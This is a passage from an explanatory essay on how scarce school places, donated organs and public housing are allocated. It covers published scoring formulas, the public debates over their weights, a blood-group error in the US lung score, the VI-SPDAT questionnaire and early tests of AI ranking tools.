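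*Propuestas gremialistas reforma al sistema de admisión escolar* (2025), from Fundación Jaime Guzmán, another think tank that wants reform, reports that many families wrongly believe the present rule takes distance or academic merit into account. Such a family could still rank its schools honestly, but it might list too few because it expected a good record to be enough.

The government first responded by replacing the random draw, for 2026 admissions, with a number computed from the pupil's identity number and the school's. An education official explained in *Educación modifica mecanismo de selección escolar para 2026* that this number stays the same however many times the system runs. If the formula is public, a family could also check their child's number. But the number, like the draw, has nothing to do with a child's effort, so the change did not address the critics' main complaint.

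In June 2026 the government proposed a larger change, which it calls mutual choice. Oversubscribed schools could fill some of their places by their own criteria, such as academic merit, before the rest were assigned at random. Schools that did so would have to reserve at least 20 per cent of places for disadvantaged pupils and 10 per cent for pupils with disabilities or permanent special educational needs. The lower house passed the bill in August with 111 votes. *Reforma al Sistema de Admisión Escolar (SAE) avanza en el Congreso* (Carmona, 2026) reported in October that the Senate's education committee had approved it in principle and sent it to the full Senate. Former education minister Harald Beyer said he understood the philosophy behind the bill but called its technical solution bad.

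The bill would change who gets the contested places without adding any. Suppose a school has 100 places and 300 applicants, leaving aside reserved places. A lottery gives each applicant a one-in-three chance. If the school filled 60 places by marks, the other 240 applicants would compete for 40 places, and their chances would fall to one in six.

Families could still rank schools honestly under such a system, as long as no school's criteria depended on where a family had ranked it. A school that wanted proof of commitment might favour families who put it first, which would bring back the guessing that Boston abolished in 2005. New York's old system had this defect, because schools could see where each applicant had ranked them and some could use that as a criterion.

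### The shortage of good schools

In the three-pupil example, some pupil goes to Z under every procedure and every priority rule. San Francisco families similarly told the district in 2020 workshops that the assignment rules would matter far less if every school were good. The economists who redesigned New York's admissions began their conclusion with "New York City needs more good schools."

A rule requiring longer lists can do little about this. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues simulated requiring every New York applicant to list at least 15 programmes. About 4,450 more pupils got a place, but about 4,300 fewer got one of their top three choices, because applicants competing for the programmes they had added pushed others down their lists. The simulation assumed that families added the programmes they wanted next, but families without time to research 15 programmes might guess instead.

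Honest rankings can at least help a district decide where to add places. If X had a second place, a and b would both go there, c would get Y, and all three pupils would have their first choice. A second place at Y would help only c. This is like comparing shadow prices, except that the gains are measured in pupils' rankings rather than as a single sum. A district could use the same calculation to decide which schools to make more like X.

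But deferred acceptance is strategy-proof only for a single round of assignments. If families knew that low rankings could lead the district to close a school, some would rank their local school above schools they prefer, to keep it open for a younger child. An AI planner that used each year's rankings to decide how many places each school offers the next year would give families the same reason to misstate their preferences.

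## Setting and revising weights in the open: organ transplants

A school district can use a lottery to choose between children with equal claims, but a lottery is harder to defend for a donated liver, because one patient may die within weeks while another can safely wait a year. Transplant authorities therefore score each patient and offer the organ to the highest scorer first. They publish the formulas, so outsiders can check the arithmetic and argue about the weights.

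In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules. Committees of doctors, patients and donor families draft them, a board votes on them, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees the network.

### Ranking liver patients by urgency

Since 2002 the network has ranked most adults who need a liver by their MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), which estimates the risk of dying within 90 days without a transplant. Scores run from 6 to 40. RadAtHand's *MELD 3.0 Calculator* uses the current formula, which the network adopted in 2023:

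MELD 3.0 = 6 + 4.56B + 11.14C + 9.09R + 0.82S − 0.24SB + 1.85A − 1.83AC, plus 1.33 for women

B, C and R are the natural logarithms of the patient's bilirubin, creatinine and INR. S is 137 minus her sodium level, and A is 3.5 minus her albumin level. Bilirubin is a waste product that a failing liver does not clear, albumin is a protein the liver makes, and INR measures how slowly the blood clots. Creatinine rises when the kidneys fail, and sodium often falls in advanced liver disease. For one imaginary woman, the sum is:

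| Term | Her result | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Female | 1.33 |
| Bilirubin | 4.0 mg/dL | 6.32 |
| Sodium | 130 mmol/L | 5.74 |
| Sodium and bilirubin together | | −2.33 |
| INR | 1.8 | 5.34 |
| Creatinine | 1.5 mg/dL | 4.52 |
| Albumin | 2.5 g/dL | 1.85 |
| Albumin and creatinine together | | −0.74 |
| Constant | | 6.00 |
| Total | | 28.03 |

Her score is 28. If her creatinine rose to 2.0, her score would be 31, and she would move ahead of everyone with a score of 29 or 30.

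A man with the same results would score 27. Women tend to have less muscle and so produce less creatinine, so a woman's kidneys are often in worse condition than a man's at the same creatinine reading. Earlier versions of MELD did not account for this and underestimated how urgently women needed a liver. OPTN added the 1.33 points to address the disparity. MDedge reports that women made up 43.7 per cent of newly registered liver patients in the year after the change, compared with 40.4 per cent in the year before it.

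MELD measures only urgency. Two patients with a score of 28 rank equally even if one would live for 30 years with a new liver and the other for three.

### Ten years of argument over kidneys

Dialysis can keep people with kidney failure alive for years, so urgency matters less in allocating kidneys. In the early 2000s, US patients moved up the list mainly by waiting. A kidney that might have worked for decades could go to someone with only a few years to live, while a young patient could get one that soon wore out and then have to rejoin the list. David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes how the network spent about ten years replacing these rules.

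In 2007 the kidney committee presented an idea for allocating kidneys called life years from transplant, or LYFT. A computer would estimate how long each patient would live with and without a transplant, and kidneys would go mainly to those who would gain the most years. Suppose a transplant would extend a 35-year-old's expected remaining life from 15 years to 30, and a 65-year-old's from 5 years to 10. LYFT would favour the younger patient, who would gain 15 years rather than 5, although the transplant would double the time each of them had left.

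Older patients objected that they would have little chance of a kidney under such a rule, however long they had waited. They objected to the rule's goal, so a more accurate prediction of survival would not have answered them. In 2011 the committee suggested instead giving most kidneys to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. Federal officials warned that this could break the law against age discrimination, and the committee dropped it.

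The board approved a compromise in 2013, and it took effect in December 2014. The 20 per cent of kidneys likely to last longest go first to the 20 per cent of adult patients likely to live longest after a transplant. A formula estimates each patient's survival from age, diabetes, time on dialysis and any previous transplant. Waiting time still largely determines who gets the other kidneys, with extra points for patients whose antibodies rule out most donors. Waiting time now counts from the start of dialysis, even if a doctor took years to put the patient on the list. This helped Black patients in particular, whom doctors had often referred late.

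Throughout the dispute, a separate research body, the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, ran records of real patients and donors through each proposed rule and published the results, so people could see how many transplants each age group would receive before anyone adopted the rule. The registry forecast that the compromise would add 8,380 years of life for each year's transplants. A rule that only maximised life-years would have added more, so the forecast also indicated roughly what the network was giving up to preserve older patients' chances of a transplant.

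Robinson credits the result to public participation, openness, forecasting and later auditing. The case for this is strong, because the final rule included changes to the first proposal that objectors had asked for. But the old rules stayed in force for the whole decade, and the people who could travel to hearings were rarely the sickest.

### A five-year limit in Britain

Britain adopted a liver allocation system closer to LYFT in March 2018. For each donated liver, the Transplant Benefit Score estimates how long each patient would survive over the next five years with and without the transplant. The liver goes to the patient with the largest difference.

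The five-year limit favored older patients. Suppose a 30-year-old would live for 3.8 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.7 with one, while a 62-year-old would live for 2.0 and 4.2. The older patient gains 2.2 years and the younger one 0.9, because anything the younger patient gains after year five is not counted. According to agediscrimination.info, younger patients were waiting an average of 156 days longer than those over 60.

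The limit could also disadvantage people with liver cancer, whose scores are calculated with separate equations. Someone with a small tumour may survive for some time without a transplant and so appear to gain little from one, but the tumour can grow until a transplant is no longer possible.

NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, had also noticed problems when its statisticians tried to update the score with newer data in 2021 and got unexpected results. The organisation's *National Liver Offering Scheme* describes how they then examined which year's registrations the survival model used as its baseline, and why advisers agreed to change that baseline. The updated estimates came into use on 4 October 2022.

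In March 2023, a group of doctors and researchers argued in *The Lancet* that patients and clinicians need algorithms whose decisions they can understand (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*). NHS Blood and Transplant reports that in May, following discussions in its monitoring committee, it set to zero the factor for whether a patient was already in hospital. None of these changes removed the five-year limit.

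Allen, Taylor and colleagues found in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2024) that overall deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years and survival after transplant did not get worse. The scheme therefore met its stated objective while younger patients waited longer, and a monitor who checked only that objective would have reported a success.

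### Restoring time lost to a race adjustment

American patients who are not yet on dialysis can start accruing waiting time for a kidney once their estimated kidney function falls to 20, on a scale where a healthy young adult scores about 100. Laboratories estimate kidney function from the level of creatinine in the blood. A widely used equation from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher creatinine on average at the same measured kidney function.

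The multiplier made Black patients' kidneys look healthier. A patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 had 20.9 on record and could not begin accruing waiting time until the unadjusted estimate fell to about 17.3. If function was declining by 3 points a year, the patient lost about 11 months of waiting time.

The published equation included the multiplier. Doctors, researchers and medical students campaigned against it, and in September 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended an equation without race. The network banned race-based estimates from its rules in July 2022.

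The network then took the rarer step of correcting past cases as well. From January 2023, hospitals had a year to identify Black patients on their lists who would have qualified sooner and to apply for the waiting time they had missed. By mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 patients had received credit for an average of about two years of waiting time each.

The correction created no extra kidneys, so other patients dropped back relative to those who gained waiting time. That seems fair, since the other patients had been ahead partly because of the faulty estimate. But restored time could not help people who had died waiting, or whose doctors had never listed them because their kidneys looked too healthy.

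### Choosing the weights for lungs

Until 2023, the US transplant network allocated lungs by zone. Patients within 250 nautical miles of the donor hospital came first, so a very sick patient 251 miles away could rank below a much healthier one 249 miles away. On 9 March 2023, the network replaced the zones with a single weighted score out of 100. Its board changed the weights in an emergency vote in November 2025, and the new weights took effect in May 2026.

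| Criterion | Weight from March 2023 | Weight from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival over the next year without a transplant) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over the five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood group | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies that rule out donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height | 5 | 4.72 |
| Aged under 18 when listed | 20 | 18.89 |
| Previously donated an organ while alive | 5 | 4.72 |
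| Closeness to the donor hospital | 10 | 15 |

Each weight is the most points a patient can get for that criterion, and a rating scale determines how many of them she actually gets. The 2023 scale for urgency, which OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives in full, was

points = 25 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

where d is the number of days the patient can expect to live over the next year without a transplant. A patient with 60 days gets 14.3 points and one with 30 days gets 18.9, a difference of 4.6. Between 330 days and 300, the difference is only 0.4. A 16-year-old who was sure to survive the year would get no points for urgency but 20 for age, and so would rank just above an adult with 30 days to live if they were otherwise equal.

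*Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) explains how the lung committee arrived at the first set of weights. Analysts first worked out what weights the old rules had implied. Closeness accounted for 81 per cent and medical priority for only 10 per cent, which surprised people who thought of the system as medical.

The committee then invited the public to compare criteria in pairs, much as researchers have done for kidney exchange. The 196 people who took part favoured children, survival before and after transplant, and patients who are biologically hard to match. They generally ranked efficiency low, but participants from the organisations that recover and deliver organs ranked it higher. Because so few people volunteered, the result depended on who heard about the exercise.

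The registry then simulated ten sets of weights in two rounds. In the second round, it predicted 435 deaths on the waiting list under the old rules, 260 if urgency and later survival had equal weight, and 231 if urgency had twice the weight of later survival. The committee still chose equal weights, which were closer to the preferences in the public exercise. The predicted share of recipients dying within two years of a transplant hardly differed, at 23.4 per cent with equal weights and 23.7 per cent with double weight on urgency.

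Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used machine learning on the simulation data to map such trade-offs. They found, for example, that raising the weight on childhood above 30 per cent would not benefit children further. The committee used their charts to narrow its choices. In 2026 the scores are still fixed equations, and no learning system revises them as new patients arrive.

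Later studies suggest that the new score saved lives. RT reports that the most urgent 5 per cent of patients were a third as likely to die on the waiting list as under the pre-2017 rules. Medical care also improved over those years, so the score may not be the only cause.

### The fault that disadvantaged blood group O

Patients of any blood group can accept lungs from group O donors, but group O patients can normally accept only those lungs. The old rules protected group O patients by ranking patients with the donor's blood group ahead of other compatible patients within each zone. The new score replaced that priority with points.

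OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants* reports that transplants to group O patients fell from 308 to 276 in the first three months, although the simulations had predicted an improvement. The network's staff investigated the difference and found that the simulations had let group O patients receive lungs from donors of any blood group. The committee had therefore based its weights partly on transplants that doctors could not have performed.

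The published weight of 5 for blood group was also misleading. The rating scale was so steep that a patient who could accept half of all donors received only 5 × (100^0.5 − 1)/99, or about 0.45 points. Group O patients received that score, while group A patients received 0.05. On 27 September 2023 the network raised the group O score to 5 and the group A score to 0.30 without changing the weight.

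The number of people the fault harmed is disputed. The Chicago Tribune's *Error in new lung transplant algorithm harmed sick and dying patients* (2024) reports that the network estimated 35 lost transplants for group O patients in the first three months, while a University of Colorado team calculated 138. *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the repaired score had been in force from the start, group O patients would have received 58 more transplants by late September and 4.6 fewer of them would have died. Deaths in other groups would have risen by about the same number, so total deaths would have stayed at around 105.

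The network found the fault through monitoring, and it was repaired within seven months of launch. Surgeons still had reason to complain about how the network disclosed it. In January 2024 the leaders of the American Society of Transplant Surgeons wrote that the network had left the error "hidden in plain sight" in the middle of a report. The network refused to publish its analysis of the cause, saying that confidentiality encourages staff to be candid. Staff may speak more freely in confidential interviews, but that is a poor reason to withhold a description of how the simulation went wrong.

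Public comment had not caught the error, because the people debating the weights had no access to the simulation's workings. The network also could not compensate the lung patients who had lost out by giving them extra waiting time, as it did for kidney patients. Waiting time only breaks ties between lung patients, so extra time would hardly have helped them.

The repair helped but did not make chances equal. Lyden and colleagues found that group O patients received transplants at 40 per cent of the rate for comparable group A patients before the change, and at 52 per cent of that rate afterwards.

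### Asking a review board for more points

No formula covers every illness, so the ranking system lets doctors appeal to a review board for a higher score than the formula gives a patient. Under the 2023 lung rules, nine members of a twelve-person board consider each request before it takes effect. They can award points for urgency, expected survival, biology or access, but not for closeness to the donor.

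An exception that raises one patient's score moves other patients down the list. Suppose ten patients have scores one point apart, from 20 to 29, and the board raises the lowest-scoring patient to 28.5. She passes eight people, none of whom has become less ill or had a chance to reply. Each hospital has a reason to request exceptions for its own patients, and if many are granted, patients without one need higher and higher scores to get an organ.

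For years, patients with certain liver cancers received extra MELD points for transplant priority every three months, whether or not they had become sicker. Since 2019, a national board has usually set these patients' exception scores a few points below the median score of recent recipients in the area. If that median rises, the exception scores rise with it, so these patients keep roughly the same place in the queue instead of moving ahead of others.

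A sudden increase in exception requests can also be a warning about the formula. Lung registrations with at least one such request rose from 38 in the three months before the new score to 120 in the three months after. The figures do not show how many were for group O patients, and doctors may simply have been trying out a new procedure. But a review board that sorted requests by blood group, height and diagnosis every month might notice a fault before it appeared in the transplant figures.

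An exception can stay in place after the fault that prompted it is fixed. When the network corrected the blood group points, UNOS's *Implementation notice* told hospitals that they could withdraw exceptions their patients no longer needed. Withdrawing one would move the hospital's patient down the list, so the network was relying on hospitals to act against their patients' interests.

### Organs offered out of order

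A published score matters only if people follow the ranking. The organisations that recover organs sometimes skip patients at the top of the list, often because they fear that an organ will spoil while they wait through several refusals. Wilkerson (2025) reports in *AOOS Workgroup Update* that these out-of-sequence allocations rose from about 1 per cent in 2019 to about 18 per cent in 2024. Halpern, Singh and colleagues (2025) note in *Allocation Out of Sequence in Lung Transplant* that skipping patients may help to place medically complex organs but may also worsen existing inequities.

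The federal government responded by tightening its oversight. HRSA had already begun to separate the network's board from UNOS, the contractor that had run the whole system for more than 35 years. An independent board of 34 members took over after a special election, though UNOS still ran the matching system at the start of 2026. In August 2025 the government launched a public dashboard of organs allocated out of order. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* gives the rate of out-of-order allocation in June 2025 as 15.2 per cent.

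HRSA also linked the rise to the lung score, which had increased the distances lungs travelled and the number of hospitals near the top of each list. The score can't be the whole explanation, because the overall rise began three years before it took effect. In November 2025 the board nevertheless voted 30 to 2 for an emergency change that raised the weight on closeness from 10 to 15.

The new rating scale for closeness, which the table of weights doesn't show, matters more than the new weight. Under the old formulas, a patient 100 nautical miles from the donor got 1.7 more points than one 1,000 miles away. The difference is now 9.45 points. If the distant patient can expect to live 60 days without a transplant, and an otherwise equal nearby patient 120, the distant patient used to rank 4.6 points ahead and now ranks 3.5 points behind. For distances up to 400 miles, the change has almost no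 effect on the gap between patients.

Patient groups and doctors protested, and many of the comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* state that the lung committee unanimously opposed the change. The minutes from OPTN (2025) show that the committee was unanimously uncomfortable with changing the score, partly because out-of-order allocation was already falling back towards its earlier level. But it also voted 9 to 0, with 3 abstentions, that this version would be the most responsible one if the board insisted on acting. Its hurried modelling suggested that a weight above 15 would increase deaths on the waiting list, and that short patients were at particular risk even at 15.

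The stronger complaint is about procedure. The board used its emergency powers to skip public comment before the vote, but the change did not take effect until 7 May 2026. Neeraj Sinha, who works for one of the network's member institutions but commented in a personal capacity, argued that a six-month delay showed there was no emergency. Sinha also pointed out that nobody had modelled how the original score, the 2023 repair and the new cut in group O patients' points from 5 to 4.72 would together affect those patients. The resolution does limit the damage from a mistake, because the new weights expire after twelve months unless the board adopts or replaces them following public comment.

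By April 2026 the network had also drafted its first standard definition of an organ "offer". Until then it had consistently tracked only transplanted organs, so auditors could not see everyone an organisation had skipped. The board's August agenda listed the new policy on offers for public comment in September.

Even perfect compliance would not help a patient whose hospital has entered the wrong settings. HRSA (2025) told the board that an audit at one hospital had found four heart patients listed as accepting only donors aged 98 or 99. They would never have received an offer, however high their scores.

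## Ranking need when there is too little: public housing

Housing agencies have to rank people mostly by what they say about themselves, whereas transplant scores depend largely on blood tests, which are hard to fake. In the United States, public housing authorities rent subsidised apartments to poor households, and other agencies find homes for people who live in shelters or on the street. Both have far more applicants than homes. In *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*, Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues (2025) count 75,312 homeless people in Los Angeles in January 2024 and 22,266 permanent housing units, most of which already had tenants.

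### Four ways to fill a vacancy

Agencies commonly rank applicants by how long they have waited, give them points for need, or hold a lottery. They may also let applicants choose among homes. Suppose four people want a home, and a flat beside a hospital becomes vacant, followed by one beside a school.

| Applicant | Years waiting | Need points | Fit of hospital flat (out of 10) | Fit of school flat (out of 10) |
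|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 6 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Bo | 5 | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Cy | 2 | 15 | 4 | 7 |
| Di | 1 | 12 | 6 | 3 |

| Rule | Hospital flat | School flat | Average need of those housed | Total fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | Ada | Bo | 6 | 5 |
| Need points | Cy | Di | 13.5 | 7 |
| Lottery | Anyone | Anyone | 9.75 on average | 10.5 on average |
| Waiting time, with choice | Bo | Ada | 6 | 17 |
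| Need points, with choice | Di | Cy | 13.5 | 13 |

Ranking by waiting time rewards patience, but it favors people who are able to wait and who knew to apply early. A points system houses the people who are worst off. A lottery gives all four applicants the same one-in-two chance. Letting applicants choose produces the best fit, because Ada can pass up the hospital flat and wait for the one she wants. The agency still needs a rule for who chooses first, and it can use any of the other three methods for that.

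In the example, choice improves the fit without changing who gets a home, but in practice it can also change who gets one. If refusing an offer means going to the bottom of the list, someone with a tolerable room at her sister's may refuse a flat that doesn't suit her, while someone sleeping in a car will accept it. A take-it-or-leave-it rule therefore directs homes to people with the worst alternatives, but it puts some of them in homes that don't suit them.

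Arnosti and Shi (2017) find in *Design of Lotteries and Waitlists for Affordable Housing Allocation* that this conflict between fit and targeting is unavoidable when many applicants have little need. A single lottery covering all the buildings achieves close to the best possible fit. Making it harder to take part achieves close to the best targeting, because people with good alternatives don't bother. Targeting is more likely to be worth the loss of fit if a few applicants are far worse off than the rest.

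### What choice was worth in Cambridge

The economist Daniel Waldinger estimated the size of this trade-off with waiting-list data from Cambridge, Massachusetts, where applicants could choose among public housing developments with different waits. Someone who picks a development with a three-year wait over one with a one-year wait shows that she values the first enough to wait two more years for it. Waldinger used such choices to estimate what applicants wanted, then simulated who would get which apartment under other rules.

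*Targeting In-Kind Transfers Through Market Design* (Waldinger 2018), a draft of a study published in 2021, estimates that tenants gained more than $6,500 a year when they could choose their apartments. Without choice, the apartments went to people who were worse off, but the gains were 30 per cent lower. Restricting choice helps people who would accept any apartment and hurts applicants who care a great deal about where they live and can wait for the place they want.

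If the average gain is $6,500, the gain without choice would be about $4,550. A planner should then restrict choice only if it values a dollar's gain to the tenants housed that way at least 1.43 times as much as a dollar's gain to the tenants housed under choice. If the value of extra money is proportional to one divided by income, as in the example of the two bidders, the first group's incomes would have to be about 30 per cent lower than the second's. Waldinger (2019) finds that the preferred system depends on how much society wants to redistribute, but also that many cities use systems that would be suboptimal in Cambridge.

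Giving priority to low-income applicants while letting them choose avoids much of the conflict. Waldinger (2017) found that this combination improved targeting without making the matches worse, much like the last row of the example.

All these figures come from a model of one city, and they assume that applicants understood the waits they were choosing between. Other cities may have different apartments and applicants. They could run similar simulations cheaply, since those in *Allocation of the Limited Subsidies for Affordable Housing* (Been, O'Regan and Waldinger, 2019) were built from publicly available data.

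### Why a lottery near the cutoff can help

A points rule is not strategy-proof, because applicants can gain by overstating their need. *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (Li and Qiu, 2026) cites a federal report that some public housing applicants understated their income and hid assets. The paper studies how a planner should allocate homes when it can't check what applicants tell it.

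Suppose applicants' true need scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and there are homes for 40 per cent of them. If everyone were honest, the cutoff would be 60. Suppose also that the time, paperwork and worry of adding each false point offset a twentieth of a home's value to the applicant. Someone with a true score of 59 would add a few points to get a home, so people just above 60 would have to add some too. The cutoff would rise until it reached 80. Someone with a true score of 60 would then have to add 20 points, which would offset the home's full value, so nobody below 60 would try.

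The homes would go to the same people as under honest reporting. But everyone with a true score between 60 and 80 would have to exaggerate, and their efforts would use up a quarter of the homes' total value.

Now suppose the chance of getting a home rises steadily from zero at 50 points to certainty at 70. Each extra point raises an applicant's chance by five percentage points. That is worth a twentieth of a home, exactly what the applicant loses by claiming a false point. Nobody gains by exaggerating, and the agency fills the same number of homes. One home in 16 goes to someone with a true score below 60. On average, that person scores about 7 points lower than the person who misses out.

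Once we count the effort saved, everyone with a true score between 50 and 80 can expect to be better off, and nobody is worse off. This includes an applicant with a score of 65, who now has a one-in-four chance of getting nothing but would otherwise have put effort worth three-quarters of the home's value into exaggerating.

Li and Qiu prove that when there are enough applicants and homes, a planner that values both accurate ranking and applicants' welfare does best with some randomness around the cutoff. A planner that put more weight on accuracy would randomize over a narrower band and allow some exaggeration above it.

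The proof depends on several assumptions. Everyone values a home equally and needs the same effort to add each false point to their score. The planner knows how true scores are distributed but cannot verify any one person's. The only penalty for overstating need is the effort it takes, and there is none for understating it. Li and Qiu leave open what happens if some people can exaggerate with less effort than others, which is likely if some have a skilled adviser.

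The cost of lying also matters a lot. If claiming a false point of need cost only a hundredth of a home's value, then to remove every reason to exaggerate, each point could raise an applicant's chance of a home by only one percentage point. The lottery would have to include about 89 per cent of applicants, and even the neediest would have roughly a one-in-nine chance of missing out. Checking people's claims would usually be better.

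### The VI-SPDAT questionnaire

The best-known points system for homeless people in North America is the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool). OrgCode and Community Solutions created it in 2013 by merging their existing tools, according to *Looking Back at the VI-SPDAT Before Moving Forward* (Moses and Oliva, 2022). It was free to download, and more than a thousand communities came to use it.

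OrgCode and Community Solutions' *Vulnerability Index* (2015) scores adults from 0 to 17. A person gets one point for being 60 or over, another for having taken an ambulance four or more times in six months, and another for having talked to the police that often. Other questions ask whether the person has recently been beaten up, shares needles, owes money or has planned activities that make them feel happy. In Los Angeles, a score of 8 or more once put a person in the queue for permanent supportive housing, which combines an affordable home with help from a case manager.

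The VI-SPDAT score was a poor proxy for vulnerability. *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023), the report of the three-year CESTTRR project in Los Angeles, compared people's answers with what later happened to them. The researchers had worked with homeless people and service providers to define vulnerability as the risk of adverse events such as jail, hospitalisation, psychiatric holds and death. The VI-SPDAT was not much better than a random guess at predicting these events.

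It also gave lower scores to Black and Latino people. The Los Angeles Times' *Black and Latino homeless people rank lower on L.A.'s housing priority list* (2023) reports an analysis by the Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, of more than 130,000 surveys. In 2021, 67 per cent of white people under 25 scored high enough for the top priority group, compared with 56 per cent of Latino and 46 per cent of Black people of that age. Among older adults, the shares were 39, 35 and 33 per cent respectively.

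A gap in scores does not by itself prove bias, because the groups might differ in need. CESTTRR provided stronger evidence by finding that Black and Latino clients generally scored lower than white clients even when they were more likely to suffer adverse events afterwards. One possible reason is distrust. Dennis Culhane, a professor of social policy, suggested that stigmatising questions made Black people more hesitant to discuss their history with doctors or the police. In Li and Qiu's model nobody has a reason to understate their need, so a lottery near the cutoff would not help people who lose points by keeping quiet.

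The effect on who got homes is less clear. A 2018 report by the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA) found that Black people were slightly overrepresented among those in its permanent housing programmes, but the report's data also included people who had found homes on their own.

In December 2020 OrgCode announced that communities should phase out the questionnaire. It agreed with critics that the tool wasn't designed with racial or gender equity in mind. It also complained that agencies treated a "Decision Assistance Tool" as if it made the decisions, and that few had adopted the improved third version. The complaint is fair, but an overworked agency with one vacancy and hundreds of applicants can easily let the single number from a free questionnaire decide. OrgCode says it received advice that using race or gender as criteria would break fair housing law, which left the questions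 and their weights to change.

### What replaced it

CESTTRR's researchers cut the 35 questions to 19 and recalculated the weights to predict adverse events. On past records, a measure of accuracy improved by 11 per cent. Their measure of bias fell from 5.9 to 0.7 per cent for Black clients and from 3.2 to 0.2 per cent for Latino clients. Homeless people and service providers then rewrote most of the questions. Interviewers now have instructions not to ask the questions at a first meeting.

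The result is the Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool, or LA HAT. Los Angeles County's *A Path to Equity* (2025) describes a gradual introduction during 2025 as staff completed training, followed by an evaluation of whether the new scores are fairer. The evaluation matters because people may answer the reworded questions differently. *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026) advertises more sessions in April 2026 and confirms that the tool replaces the VI-SPDAT for adults.

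The new tool also depends on a proxy. A person who avoids hospitals leaves no hospital record, and someone in a heavily policed neighbourhood is more likely to go to jail. The weights can reproduce these differences even if every answer is true. CESTTRR also warns that a fair ranking of vulnerability does not settle who should get which home, since some very vulnerable people may do well with less intensive help. It recommends against requiring a minimum score for housing.

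Other communities chose differently. Austin ECHO's *Coordinated Assessment Policy* (2021) describes a local tool whose score counts only when several eligible people compete for the same opening. *Triage and Assessment Tools*, an undated notice from the Canadian Alliance to End Homelessness (CAEH), said nobody had yet released a replacement for the full set of VI-SPDAT questionnaires.

### Trials of AI

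AI could help agencies predict who will need a home or decide who gets one. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, researchers built a model to identify which tenants facing eviction were most likely to become homeless, so that the county could offer them rental assistance first. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that the model was at least 20 per cent more effective than simpler methods. The researchers ran it without letting it affect decisions, which tested only its predictions, and were designing a randomised trial to test whether the assistance keeps people housed.

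Johnston and colleagues asked 13 Los Angeles policymakers about a system that would assign each person to a queue for supportive housing, short-term rental help or services only. The system would aim to get as many people as possible out of homelessness. The policymakers welcomed the idea if humans stayed involved, but did not agree on a design. Fairness is one difficulty, because it can mean giving racial groups equal access to housing or equal chances of leaving homelessness for good. Black residents of Los Angeles's supportive housing return to homelessness much more often than other residents, so equal access would probably leave unequal outcomes.

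Language models have done worse in tests. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) had two models compare pairs of homeless households from St. Louis, combined the answers into rankings, and then repeated the process. Agreement between two runs of the same model ranged from 0.03 to 0.48, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A household's place should not depend on which day the agency ran the program. The rankings also bore almost no relation to VI-SPDAT scores, though that counts little against the models given the questionnaire's poor record.

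In a separate test, Pokharel and colleagues gave eight models, most of them larger, ten pairs of households and asked which household in each pair should get the scarcer long-term housing. Given only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, seven of the eight models generally chose the household at lower risk, whereas American homelessness policy generally puts the most vulnerable first. The prompt mentioned need but did not say which aim should come first, so the models in effect supplied their own objective.

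A follow-up paper, *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), proposes two checks that an agency could run before trusting such a ranking. One is to repeat the whole process and compare the results. The other is to count cycles, in which a model puts household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. If a model decided every pair by coin toss, about a quarter of all groups of three would form cycles. A model can do best on one check but not the other. Of three models tested on housing and emergency-room records, Llama had the fewest cycles every time, while Qwen gave the most repeatable rankings.

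Neither check can detect a perfectly consistent bias in a model. The ranking tests used models with only seven or eight billion parameters, because the researchers kept the confidential records on their own machines. The results are therefore weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, though the checks would work on any model.

### What an applicant can contest

The priority rule determines what an applicant can usefully dispute.

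| Rule | What she can dispute | What a successful complaint changes |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | The date of her application | Her place in the queue |
| Need points | Her recorded answers, or a score that misses something important | Her score |
| Lottery | Her eligibility, or whether the draw was fair | Her chance in the draw |
| Choice | A penalty for refusing an unsuitable home | Her right to another offer |

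Wrong facts are the easiest to correct, provided the applicant knows they matter. The Los Angeles Times reported on Chantel Jones, who lived in a shelter on skid row and scored too low for housing. When she asked why, her case manager did not know. Later, a case manager she trusted more gave her the survey again. This time she said more about her drinking and mental health, and her score rose. About a year later she moved into a studio apartment.

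LAHSA had guidance on repeating the survey, but it also told case managers not to volunteer the score or how it worked. The authority did not want people to feel like numbers, and Johnston and colleagues add that officials sometimes withhold such information to prevent gaming. But case managers knew the scoring, and a staff member who matched people to homes said some were notorious for giving everyone on their caseload a 17. Secrecy did little to stop case managers from gaming the scores, and it kept people like Jones from learning that they could ask for another survey.

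A score can also misjudge a person's need even when every answer is accurate. One charity had a client with terminal cancer who might have scored low because he or she had not been homeless for long. In such cases, its staff asked LAHSA directly for an exception. That helps people whose case managers have the time and confidence to argue for them.

An applicant can also object to an offer, for example because the flat is far from her doctor. She is less likely to change a building's entry requirements, because its funders may reserve it for veterans or people with a particular illness.

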